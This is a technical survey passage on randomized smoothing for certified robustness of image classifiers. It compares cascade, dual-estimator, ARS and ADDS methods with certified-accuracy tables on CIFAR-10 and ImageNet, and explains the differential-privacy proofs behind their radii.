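Because the procedure estimates class probabilities from samples, it also needs a lower confidence bound for A at the level where it stops, and upper bounds for all other classes at the levels above. Jeong and Shin divide the allowed failure probability equally among the levels they test. The upper bounds come from Goodman's method for several proportions at once, which relies on a large-sample approximation, so the stated failure probability is approximate. The class that limits the radius usually has enough votes for the approximation to be good.

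### What the cascade gains and loses

Jeong and Shin also fine-tuned the diffusion model for the cascade. With this model, on CIFAR-10, they obtained the following certified accuracies.

| Noise | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 75.1% | 53.3% | 32.5% | 15.3% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 52.6% | 36.7% | 24.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| Cascade | 79.6% | 40.5% | 25.0% | 16.2% | 8.8% |

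The cascade does at least as well as σ = 1.0 at every radius, and much better at small ones. The two perform almost identically at large radii because only the highest noise level can certify that far. With the 10,000 noisy copies used here, sampling limits the certified radius to about 3.2σ, or 1.6 at σ = 0.5. An image that the cascade accepts at its first level keeps its full radius because there were no earlier rejections.

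However, the cascade loses 13 points at radius 0.5 and 7 to 8 points at radius 1.0 compared with σ = 0.5. It accepts the highest noise level at which any class has a majority, even if a lower level would give a larger radius. An image with 55 percent of the votes at σ = 1.0 gets a radius of 0.13, although at σ = 0.5 it might have 99 percent and a radius of 1.16. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this, because a certified class must then stay above the higher threshold. In a test with the original diffusion model, a threshold of 0.6 raised accuracy from 81.1 to 83.9 percent but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.7 to 16.9 percent.

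The cascade also stops too early when a high noise level gives a confident wrong label. With σ = 1.0 alone, no class passed the threshold for 44 percent of CIFAR-10 images, and 8 percent received a confident wrong label. The cascade lowered the first figure to 5 percent but raised the second to 15 percent. Jeong and Shin therefore fine-tune the diffusion model to produce varied images when it cannot recover the original, which turns some confident errors into rejections.

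They describe an alternative that always uses the noise level with the largest radius, much like the searches of Alfarra and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues, but with a valid certificate. It scores each class by the largest value of σΦ⁻¹(p) across the noise levels and returns the class with the highest score. Each score changes by at most the length of the perturbation, so the certified radius is half the gap between the two highest scores.

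This certificate can be much smaller than the constant-noise radius. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.99 at σ = 1.0, for a score of 2.33, and its strongest rival has a probability of 0.001 at σ = 0.25, for a score of −0.77. The certified radius is then 1.55 instead of 2.33. Jeong and Shin report that the method often certifies more than the cascade with enough samples. But it must sample every noise level for every input, and it tends to abstain with few samples.

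### Two theorems for locally constant noise

Sun and colleagues separate the choice of noise level from the choice of label and certify each in turn. Their first theorem states the underlying principle. Suppose σ has the same value σ₀ at every point within R_σ of x, and R_c is the radius that the constant-noise formula gives at x for σ₀. Then the deployed classifier returns the same label at x and x + δ whenever

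‖δ‖ < min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof takes one line. As before, let g_σ be the classifier smoothed with noise level σ. Then

g_σ(x+δ)(x + δ) = g_σ₀(x + δ) = g_σ₀(x).

The first equality holds because x + δ lies within R_σ, where the noise level is still σ₀. The second is the constant-noise guarantee. The theorem does not restrict σ outside the ball, so σ may jump to any other value there.

In practice, both radii come from sampling, so either may be wrong. By the second theorem, if R_c is invalid with probability at most α and R_σ with probability at most β, then the smaller of the two is invalid with probability at most α + β. This follows from the union bound, because the final certificate can fail only if at least one of the two radii is invalid. The two failures don't have to be independent, so both steps could use the same noise samples.

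Sun and colleagues formalized these results and their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The check establishes that the theorems are correct, but not that the software computing the radii implements them correctly.

Dividing the failure probability reduces the certified radius only slightly. With σ = 1.0, 100,000 samples and an observed share of 99 percent, halving α from 0.001 to 0.0005 reduces the radius from 2.290 to 2.288. With an observed share of 60 percent, the radius falls from 0.2409 to 0.2401.

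### A smoothed choice followed by a smoothed label

The dual system consists of two smoothed classifiers. The first, the variance estimator, chooses a noise level from a small set such as {0.25, 0.5, 1.0}, treating each level as a class. It adds noise at its own fixed level σ_e to many copies of the input, predicts a suitable level for each copy and returns the most frequent prediction. Because σ_e is the same for every input, the constant-noise formula gives a valid radius R_σ for this choice. The second adds noise at the chosen level and returns a label with radius R_c.

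For example, suppose σ_e = 1.0 and the input is a photograph of a truck. The estimator chooses σ = 0.5 on 85 percent of the noisy copies, so R_σ = Φ⁻¹(0.85) ≈ 1.04. At σ = 0.5, the second classifier returns "truck" with probability 0.96, so R_c = 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.96) ≈ 0.88. The certified radius is the smaller value, 0.88. An attacker's perturbation of length 0.7 therefore cannot change the estimator's choice of 0.5 or the second classifier's answer of "truck".

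Now suppose only 60 percent of the copies lead to a noise level of 0.5. R_σ and the certified radius both drop to 0.25, although the label is as stable as before. A constant noise level of 0.5 would still certify a radius of 0.88. If no level has a proven majority, the system gives no certificate.

The loss may be unnecessary. Suppose the other 40 percent of the copies lead to σ = 0.25, and at that level "truck" has a radius of 0.6. Within 0.6, both levels give the same label, so switching between them would not change the prediction. A certificate that tested both levels could cover this distance, as long as it also proved that the estimator could not switch to σ = 1.0. It would need more samples, and neither theorem uses this approach.

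The estimator's noise is at least as strong as the strongest noise it can select. With 10,000 samples and half of the failure probability, R_σ cannot exceed about 3.17σ_e. If σ_e were 0.25, no input could have a final radius above 0.79, and selecting σ = 1.0 for the label would be pointless. But a larger σ_e also makes it harder for the estimator to select the same level consistently. At σ_e = 1.0, certifying a radius of 2 requires the same selection on more than 97.7 percent of very noisy copies.

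The system can abstain at either step, so an attacker may cause it to abstain by making the choice of noise level uncertain, even when the label is clear.

### Training the estimator

To create training labels for the estimator, Sun and colleagues computed the certified radius of each training image at every candidate noise level. The simplest label would be the level with the largest radius, but some wrong choices reduce the radius much more than others. In their example, one image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels, and another has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. A wrong choice removes the first image's certificate but reduces the second's radius by only 0.1.

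They therefore use soft labels, which give each level a weight proportional to exp(R), where R is its radius. The weights are about 14, 71 and 14 percent for the first image and 32, 36 and 32 percent for the second. The estimator trained on these labels picked the best level less often than one trained on ordinary labels, but it made fewer choices that greatly reduced the radius.

A second term in the loss rewards the estimator for choosing the same noise level on different noisy copies of an image. Adding this term made R_σ the limiting radius for fewer images, but the estimator also picked the best level less often. Certified accuracy rose at large radii and fell slightly at small ones. Sun and colleagues give this term more weight for images with large attainable radii, since a large R_σ doesn't help if R_c is small. They also give more weight to images whose best level is rare.

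After training the estimator, they fine-tune the classifier on images with noise at the levels the estimator chooses. On CIFAR-10, they then retrain the estimator for the new classifier, which further improves results at medium radii.

Most of the computation in training goes to the radii. On ImageNet, computing them took 42 hours on 128 GPUs, or about 5,400 GPU-hours, even with only 100 noisy copies per level. On CIFAR-10, using 100 copies instead of 10,000 hardly affected the results, nor did training the estimator on a fifth of the images. Smaller estimator networks performed about as well as the standard one.

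### Routing between expert models

The second classifier can be a different network at each noise level. The chosen level is constant within R_σ, so the system keeps using the same network there and the proof still holds. The estimator then routes each input to an expert for the chosen level.

Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with one expert for σ = 0.25 and another for σ = 1.0. When they replaced both experts with stronger ones and retrained only the router, the combined system improved. The router could also choose between networks with other kinds of certificates, and the final radius would again be the smaller of the router's radius and the chosen network's radius.

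Earlier systems routed inputs between two networks. In 2021, Mueller and colleagues used a deterministic certificate for the router. *Robust and Accurate* (2022) smoothed both the router and the robust network and computed a valid radius for the whole system. Routing by the entropy of the robust network's output, which measures that network's uncertainty, worked better than routing with a separate network. The dual system extends this approach to more than two networks.

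### Results on CIFAR-10

The table shows certified accuracy with 10,000 noisy copies per step. "Ready-made" means Sun and colleagues used an existing diffusion model and classifier without further training. Both fine-tuned systems select σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0.

| System | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
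| Fixed σ = 0.25, ready-made | 86.6% | 73.9% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 0.5, ready-made | 73.5% | 62.2% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, ready-made | 48.0% | 39.9% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |
| Dual, ready-made | 68.3% | 55.3% | 41.3% | 29.0% | 19.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 76.5% | 54.8% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 21.3% | 11.4% | 5.3% |
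| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 57.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 24.7% | 12.5% | 6.7% |

The fine-tuned dual system certifies more images than the cascade at every radius except 0, where it is 6 points behind. Its largest advantage in the table is 6.1 points, at radius 0.5. Sun and colleagues express the gains at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 as relative improvements of 15.6, 20.0 and 15.7 percent. Another version of their paper gives figures for the dual system that differ by up to 1.5 points, which does not affect these comparisons.

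The dual system compares less favourably with constant noise. At σ = 0.5, the ready-made classifier beats even the fine-tuned dual system at every tested radius up to 1.25. Without fine-tuning, the dual system is behind σ = 0.5 up to radius 1.5 and behind σ = 1.0 at larger radii. The comparison with the fine-tuned dual system probably understates the advantage of constant noise, because the constant-noise classifier was not fine-tuned. In Jeong and Shin's experiments at constant σ = 0.5, fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy from 50.6 to 52.7 percent at radius 0.5 and from 31.0 to 32.4 percent at radius 1.0.

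The fine-tuned dual system beats every constant level in the table at radii of 1.5 and above. At radius 2.0, only σ = 1.0 can produce a certificate, and the dual system cannot give any image a larger radius than its second classifier does at that level. Its lead over constant σ = 1.0 at that radius, 6.7 percent against 4.9 percent, must therefore come from fine-tuning and not from the choice of noise.

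The ready-made rows also show how much the estimator lowers certified accuracy. If it always chose the level with the largest radius for the correct class, and R_σ were never the smaller radius, the system would certify at least as many images as the best constant level at every radius. At radius 0.5 it would certify at least 57.0 percent, but the dual system reached 41.3 percent. The gap of about 16 points comes from images for which the estimator chose a poor level or could not certify its choice to a large enough radius.

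Using only two noise levels, 0.25 and 0.5, reduces this loss. With these levels, the ready-made dual system had an accuracy of 78.4 percent and certified 48.4 percent of images at radius 0.5 and 25.9 percent at 1.0. Compared with a constant σ = 0.5, it gained 5 points at radius 0 and lost at most 3 points elsewhere. Adding 0.75 to the usual three levels lowered certified accuracy at every tested radius. More levels mean more boundaries between them, and R_σ is close to zero near each boundary.

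### Results on ImageNet

On ImageNet, both systems choose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0.

| System | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5, ready-made | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1.0, ready-made | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Dual, ready-made | 67.8% | 54.6% | 40.4% | 28.0% | 15.6% |
| Cascade, fine-tuned | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
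| Dual, fine-tuned | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The dual system is ahead of the cascade by 3 to 7 points at the three middle radii, but behind by 1 point at radius 0 and by 8 points at radius 2.0. It loses at 2.0 because the cascade tries σ = 1.0 first and accepts every image that this level can certify to that radius. The dual system has to choose σ = 1.0 and also certify that choice to a radius of 2.0.

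The dual system looks much better in another version of the paper, where the comparison uses the figures Jeong and Shin reported for a different classifier. That classifier certified only 27.5 percent of images at radius 1.0.

Here too, a constant σ = 0.5 without fine-tuning matches or beats the fine-tuned dual system up to radius 1.5, by 0.4 points at radius 0, about 4 points at 0.5 and 1.0, and 1.2 points at 1.5. At radius 2.0, σ = 0.5 certifies nothing, while the dual system certifies 17 percent. Varying the noise therefore extends the range of certified radii but somewhat lowers certified accuracy at smaller radii.

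Even this benefit depends partly on the number of samples. The zero at radius 2.0 occurs because 10,000 samples can certify a radius of at most 1.6 at σ = 0.5. A million samples would raise that limit to about 2.2. Increasing the constant noise to σ = 0.7 would also raise it to 2.2 with the original 10,000 samples, so a single noise level could certify some images at radius 2 without an estimator. Neither paper reports results for such an intermediate level, which would be the most informative comparison.

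Jeong and Shin object to comparisons with the best constant σ at each radius, because no single classifier achieves all of those results. This is a fair objection to combining the rows for σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, but it doesn't apply to σ = 0.5 alone, which is a single deployable classifier. Only someone who needs certificates beyond that classifier's sampling limit has a reason to use the dual system or the cascade.

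### The Lipschitz proof and the limit on noise ratios

The type of proof makes no difference to the flexibility of Sun and colleagues' method, although they attribute the flexibility to it. They say Súkeník and colleagues showed that proofs based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma don't allow a reasonably flexible σ(x), and that a proof based on Lipschitz continuity gets around this.

The limit of a few percent applies to any proof that compares two points with different noise levels and uses only p_A, because no such proof can rule out the worst-case classifier. It also applies to the Lipschitz certificate of Bergstrom and colleagues.

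The Lipschitz step in the dual system's proof applies only to points with the same noise level, and either proof of the constant-noise formula is enough for those points.

R_σ avoids the limit. On CIFAR-10, a drop from σ = 0.5 to 0.25 is about ten times larger than the limit allows for p_A = 0.999. The dual system never has to compare points on opposite sides of this jump, because its certificate ends before the jump. However, it needs a second vote, and images near a jump have small certified radii.

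The cascade can certify across a jump in noise level. It may stop at σ = 0.5 for x and at σ = 1.0 for x + δ, and its certificate covers both if the label is the same. This doesn't contradict the limit either, because the limit applies to a proof that uses the class probabilities at x for only one of the two noise levels, and the cascade measures them at both.

### Certification time

Both methods need more sampling than constant noise. For a CIFAR-10 image with 10,000 copies per step, Sun and colleagues measured 14.07 seconds for constant noise and 22.58 seconds for the dual system, an increase of 60 percent. The time doesn't double because the dual system's estimator uses a smaller network than the classifier. The cascade took 20.21 seconds on average, with 14.07 seconds for images where it stops at the first level, 28.14 at the second and 42.21 at the third.

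Some work from 2026 tries to reduce the computation needed for sampling. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet images with 100,000 copies each at over 1,500 GPU-hours. It attributes this to the standard procedure estimating p_A from scratch for every image, and studies how to share information between images so that a new one needs fewer passes through the network. Lin and colleagues focus especially on small devices that cannot run many copies in parallel. Both papers describe smoothing with one noise level for all inputs. Since R_σ and R_c come from the same formula, a faster way to compute a lower bound on the leading probability could speed up both steps of the dual system, provided the bound's probability of failure is known.

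## Splitting the noise between two steps

A classifier can adapt to its input without computing anything from the clean image. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (ARS; Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) divides the noise between two steps. In the first step, the classifier uses a very noisy copy of the image to decide how to process the image for the second, for example by masking the background. One certificate covers both steps, because the decision depends only on data that already contains noise. ARS therefore needs no memory, no limit on how fast the decision can change and no separate certificate for the decision.

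### How well an observer can tell two inputs apart

The proof comes from differential privacy, a theory of publishing statistics without revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. The publisher adds noise, and the theory bounds how well an observer of the noisy result can tell which of two datasets produced it. In randomized smoothing, the inputs x and x + δ take the place of the two datasets. If their noisy versions are hard to tell apart, no classifier that sees only those versions can treat the two inputs very differently.

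Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, measure this difficulty by the errors of an observer who sees one noisy output and guesses which input produced it. There are two possible errors: guessing x + δ when the input was x, and guessing x when it was x + δ. In f-differential privacy, a function f gives a lower bound on the second error rate for each value α of the first.

For Gaussian noise, f depends on a single number μ, the distance between the two centres divided by the noise level:

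G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

An observer who balances the two error rates is wrong 31 percent of the time at μ = 1 and about 7 percent of the time at μ = 3.

The base classifier f from the earlier sections can play the observer. Suppose it guesses x whenever it returns class A, and x + δ otherwise. At x, it guesses wrongly with probability 1 − p_A. At x + δ, it must then return A with probability at least

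G_μ(1 − p_A) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − μ).

With μ = ‖δ‖/σ, this is the bound behind the constant-noise formula.

The privacy version of the proof is useful because it comes with two general rules. Processing a noisy output further never makes the inputs easier to tell apart, so the network that reads the output can be arbitrarily complicated. Dong and colleagues also give an exact rule for combining several noisy outputs in sequence, where each step can use the earlier outputs.

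### Combining two noisy steps

Let the two outputs be

m₁ = x + z₁ and m₂ = h(x, m₁) + z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussian noise at levels σ₁ and σ₂. The function h describes how the first output changes the processing of the image. For every fixed m₁, it must satisfy one condition: moving x by δ moves h by at most ‖δ‖.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best observer needs only the logarithm of the density ratio between x + δ and x. For one Gaussian output from x, this logarithm is normally distributed with mean −μ²/2 and variance μ². For two outputs, the logarithms add. In the worst case, h moves by exactly ‖δ‖ whatever m₁ was, so the second logarithm has the same distribution for every m₁ and is independent of the first. Their sum is normal with variance μ₁² + μ₂² and mean −(μ₁² + μ₂²)/2. The observer therefore faces the same problem as with a single output and

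μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²) = ‖δ‖√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

The two steps together act like a single step with the effective noise level

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²),

and the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)) as before. Here p_A is the probability that the whole two-step process returns A. Further steps add further terms 1/σᵢ² under the root.

Lyu and colleagues use the same noise level in both steps, σ₁ = σ₂ = √2σ. For an effective σ of 0.5, each step has a noise level of about 0.71. If the process returns A with probability 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.5 has μ = 0.71 in each step and μ = 1 for the two steps combined, so the process still returns A with probability at least Φ(1.28 − 1) ≈ 0.61.

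If the second step uses the unchanged image again, the average of the two outputs has a noise level of exactly 0.5. Splitting the noise is therefore no worse than using a single step, and the formula is the same whether or not the second step adapts to the first.

### Why the decision must use the noisy image

A mask could keep the left half of a picture if one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5, and the right half otherwise. An attacker can then switch which half is kept by changing this pixel from 0.501 to 0.499.

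If the rule uses the clean pixel, the attacker's change of only 0.002 switches the mask to the other half. The second step then starts from two masked images that are typically more than 20 apart for CIFAR-10. The condition on h fails, and μ₂ is thousands of times larger than the value used in the formula. A noise level computed from the clean input fails in the same way.

If the rule reads the pixel from m₁ instead, with noise at level 0.71, the probability of keeping the left half falls from 50.06 to 49.94 percent. The term μ₁ already accounts for this change. For a fixed m₁, the mask is the same for x and x + δ, so the masked images differ by at most ‖δ‖.

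Certification in ARS repeats the whole process thousands of times. Each run draws new noise for the first step, so the mask can differ between runs, but the vote counts only the final labels. A close decision between two masks therefore doesn't reduce the certified radius if both lead to the same label. The dual system that certifies its choice of σ loses radius whenever that choice is close.

### Masks against ℓ∞ perturbations

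Lyu and colleagues apply the method to ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every input value by up to r. In d dimensions, the ℓ2 length of such a change can reach r√d, so standard smoothing certifies an ℓ∞ radius of σΦ⁻¹(p_A)/√d. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, the largest radius it can certify is about 9 of 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and little more than one on ImageNet.

In the second step of ARS, a network turns m₁ into a mask w with values between 0 and 1, and the image is multiplied by this mask pixel by pixel. An ℓ∞ perturbation of radius r then moves the masked image by at most r‖w‖₂ in ℓ₂ distance. If the mask keeps k values and removes the rest, this bound is r√k instead of r√d. The second step can therefore reduce its noise level from σ₂ to σ₂‖w‖₂/√d without changing μ₂. The new noise level depends on the input, but the certificate stays sound because the level is computed from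 m₁.

The base classifier combines the two noisy observations. The table shows the noise left in their best weighted average when σ = 0.5. It also shows the noise for a mask fixed in advance, which needs no first observation and can use the whole budget on the pixels it keeps.

| Share of pixels kept | ARS, kept pixels | ARS, removed pixels | Fixed mask, kept pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
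| 50% | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.16 |

The certified radius for a given p_A is the same in every row. A mask should raise p_A by making the important pixels clearer. A fixed mask gives the clearest view if the relevant pixels are always in the same place. ARS needs more noise in the second step to make up for the first look, but its mask can follow an object around the picture, and the classifier still sees a noisy version of anything the mask removes by mistake.

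### Results on CIFAR-10, CelebA and ImageNet

Lyu and colleagues designed two of their three tests to reward adaptation. In the first, they placed CIFAR-10 images on larger backgrounds, which add dimensions for the attacker but no information about the class. In the second, the task was to classify whether the person's mouth is slightly open in CelebA's celebrity photographs, so most of the picture is irrelevant. On these two tests, ARS raised accuracy on clean images by 1 to 15 points.

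On the third test, ordinary ImageNet classification, ARS raised certified accuracy by 1 to 1.6 points over standard smoothing. This smaller gain is a better indication of what to expect on ordinary photographs, where the object often fills much of the frame and the background can help identify it. The computation roughly doubles because each run needs a mask network as well as the classifier.

### How much the method adapts

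Sun and colleagues describe ARS as a two-stage method for the ℓ∞ norm that splits a fixed noise budget. They object that it does not adapt flexibly to each input and does not generalize to the ℓ2 norm. They base this objection only on the method's design, since they did not include ARS in their experiments.

The first objection is right about the total noise. Every image has the same effective σ, and therefore the same sampling limit on its radius. An image that could tolerate twice as much noise gets no larger certificate, and ARS cannot lower the noise on a fragile image to gain accuracy at a smaller radius. ARS does not address the problem that Sun and colleagues set out to solve. But it can vary how the noise is distributed a great deal, since the mask has a separate value for every pixel and can change completely from one image to the next.

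The second objection is too broad, because the composition theorem holds for ℓ2 perturbations and the ℓ∞ certificate is derived from it. However, the advantage of masking doesn't carry over to ℓ2, because an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on pixels that the mask keeps. The masked image can then still move by the full ‖δ‖, so the second step needs its full noise.

The difference is easier to see in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the noise variance. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, μ² is r² times the sum of the precisions of all pixels, so removing a pixel from the second look allows the others to have higher precision without increasing μ. Against an ℓ2 attacker, μ² is r² times the largest precision of any pixel, so lowering one pixel's precision doesn't allow another's to be higher.

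For ℓ2, two independent noisy copies of the image at level √2σ contain no more information about it than one copy at level σ. If y is a noisy copy at level σ and e is fresh noise at the same level, then y + e and y − e are two independent copies at level √2σ. A randomized base classifier could make this split itself, compute a mask from the first copy and apply it to the second. Its certificate would follow from the constant-noise formula. Masking may still make such a classifier easier to train.

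This equivalence applies to observations of the image itself. The theorem also allows h to compute other features of the image, provided that they never change by more than the image does. Such features could contain information that the noisy copy has lost, but Lyu and colleagues tested only masks.

### Many small steps in a diffusion model

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extend ARS to a long sequence of steps and test the extension against ℓ2 perturbations. Their method, ADDS, starts from pure noise and introduces the input gradually while a diffusion model removes the noise, whereas ordinary diffusion-based smoothing adds noise to the input once and then removes the noise.

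At each step, the diffusion model predicts the finished image x̂. ADDS replaces this prediction with

(1 − s)x̂ + sx,

where the guidance scale s is 0.8 or 0.9 in the experiments. It then mixes the result with the current noisy image and adds fresh noise. The input therefore always passes through noise before the next step can use it, and each step counts as one noisy look at x.

The original composition theorem requires every noise level to be fixed in advance, but in ADDS the diffusion model chooses the noise for each pixel based on the current image. In *Fully Adaptive Composition for Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Smith and Thakurta (2022) show how to allow noise levels chosen during the process, using a rule called a privacy filter. The process keeps a running sum of μᵢ² and must stop using the input before the sum exceeds a limit set in advance. Under this rule, the guarantee is exactly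 as good as with fixed noise levels.

ADDS tracks each pixel's total precision separately and limits it to 1/σ². If the attacker changes pixel i by rᵢ, that pixel contributes at most rᵢ²/σ² to μ². Over all pixels, μ is at most ‖δ‖/σ, which gives the usual ℓ2 radius. Once a pixel reaches its limit, its guidance stops. The remaining denoising is only further processing and doesn't count toward the limit.

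Shpilevskiy and colleagues compared ADDS with two other diffusion methods on 250 ImageNet images. Carlini and colleagues' method removes the noise in one step, while DensePure uses many. "Five votes" means finishing each noisy copy five times and taking the majority label. "One-step finish" means that ADDS removes the remaining noise at once when its budget runs out. The certified columns include only correct labels with a proven majority, at radius 0. The clean columns also include correct labels without that proof.

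| Method | Certified, σ = 1.0 | Certified, σ = 1.5 | Certified, σ = 2.0 | Clean, σ = 1.0 | Clean, σ = 1.5 | Clean, σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% | 69.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| DensePure | 57.6% | 40.0% | 25.6% | 68.4% | 58.0% | 46.4% |
| DensePure, five votes | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% | 68.4% | 55.2% | 45.2% |
| ADDS | 58.8% | 40.8% | 27.6% | 68.8% | 58.0% | 47.6% |
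| ADDS, five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% | 68.8% | 57.2% | 46.8% |
| ADDS, one-step finish | 61.2% | 44.8% | 31.2% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 48.0% |

The gains are small and mixed. Each image counts for 0.4 points, so with five votes ADDS beats DensePure by three images at σ = 1.5 and two at σ = 2.0, and loses by three at σ = 1.0. The clearest gain is at σ = 1.5, where ADDS with a one-step finish certifies 16 more images than the method of Carlini and colleagues. Shpilevskiy and colleagues explain that ADDS reaches the end of its budget with a cleaner image because the model's predictions have already filled in detail. That detail can be wrong. For example, the model might turn a blurry dog into a sharp cat.

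The printed algorithm also sets the total precision allowed for each pixel to 1/σ, while the proof requires 1/σ². The two values agree at σ = 1.0, but at σ = 1.5 and 2.0 the printed one allows too much precision and would reduce the effective noise level to 1.22 and 1.41. If the experiments used the printed value, ADDS had less noise than its competitors in the two settings where it did best, and its stated radii there are too large.

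Even with the correct budget, ADDS cannot get more information from the image than constant noise allows. Its noisy observations of a pixel have a total precision of at most 1/σ², and a randomized base classifier could generate the same sequence of observations from one noisy copy at level σ. Any gain must therefore come from better denoising, with the certificate unchanged.

### Other noise, discarded copies and adaptive attackers

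The simple addition of squares is special to Gaussian noise. According to *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (2026), accurate bounds for fully adaptive sequences are available only in the Gaussian case. The paper derives an approximate filter for other mechanisms, but that filter underestimates privacy loss in realistic settings. In a robustness certificate, that error would make the radius too large.

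*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines different kinds of noise numerically when each step's guarantee is known in advance. The two steps are randomized training and Gaussian noise on the test input. The paper builds on the link between f-differential privacy and smoothing in ARS, and certifies against attackers who change both the training data and the test input. It tests this on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

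Some adaptive classifiers discard noisy copies that look unreliable. Composition does not justify counting votes only among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) gives the example of a system that discards nine of every ten copies. If one label gets 90 percent of the remaining votes, the probability that a copy is kept and receives that label is 0.09. The constant-noise proof applies to the 0.09 rather than the 90 percent, because an attacker can also change which copies are kept.

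One published CIFAR-10 classifier counts votes only from noisy copies on which the network is more than 90 percent confident. In a test on 128 selected images, 12 had labels that changed inside the radius computed from those votes. This invalid calculation gave 60 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5. A valid calculation that kept the discarded copies in the total gave 32 percent, less than the 39 percent without any filter.

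Khilji and colleagues also apply adaptive Gaussian composition to attackers who act repeatedly. A controller makes a sequence of noisy decisions, and the attacker can choose each shift after seeing the earlier steps, whereas in ARS the attacker chooses one perturbation before the first step. The combined shift must stay within a budget. For three controllers of a simulated robot, they certified that the probability of avoiding unsafe events stays above one half under every such attack with a total shift of at most 0.02.
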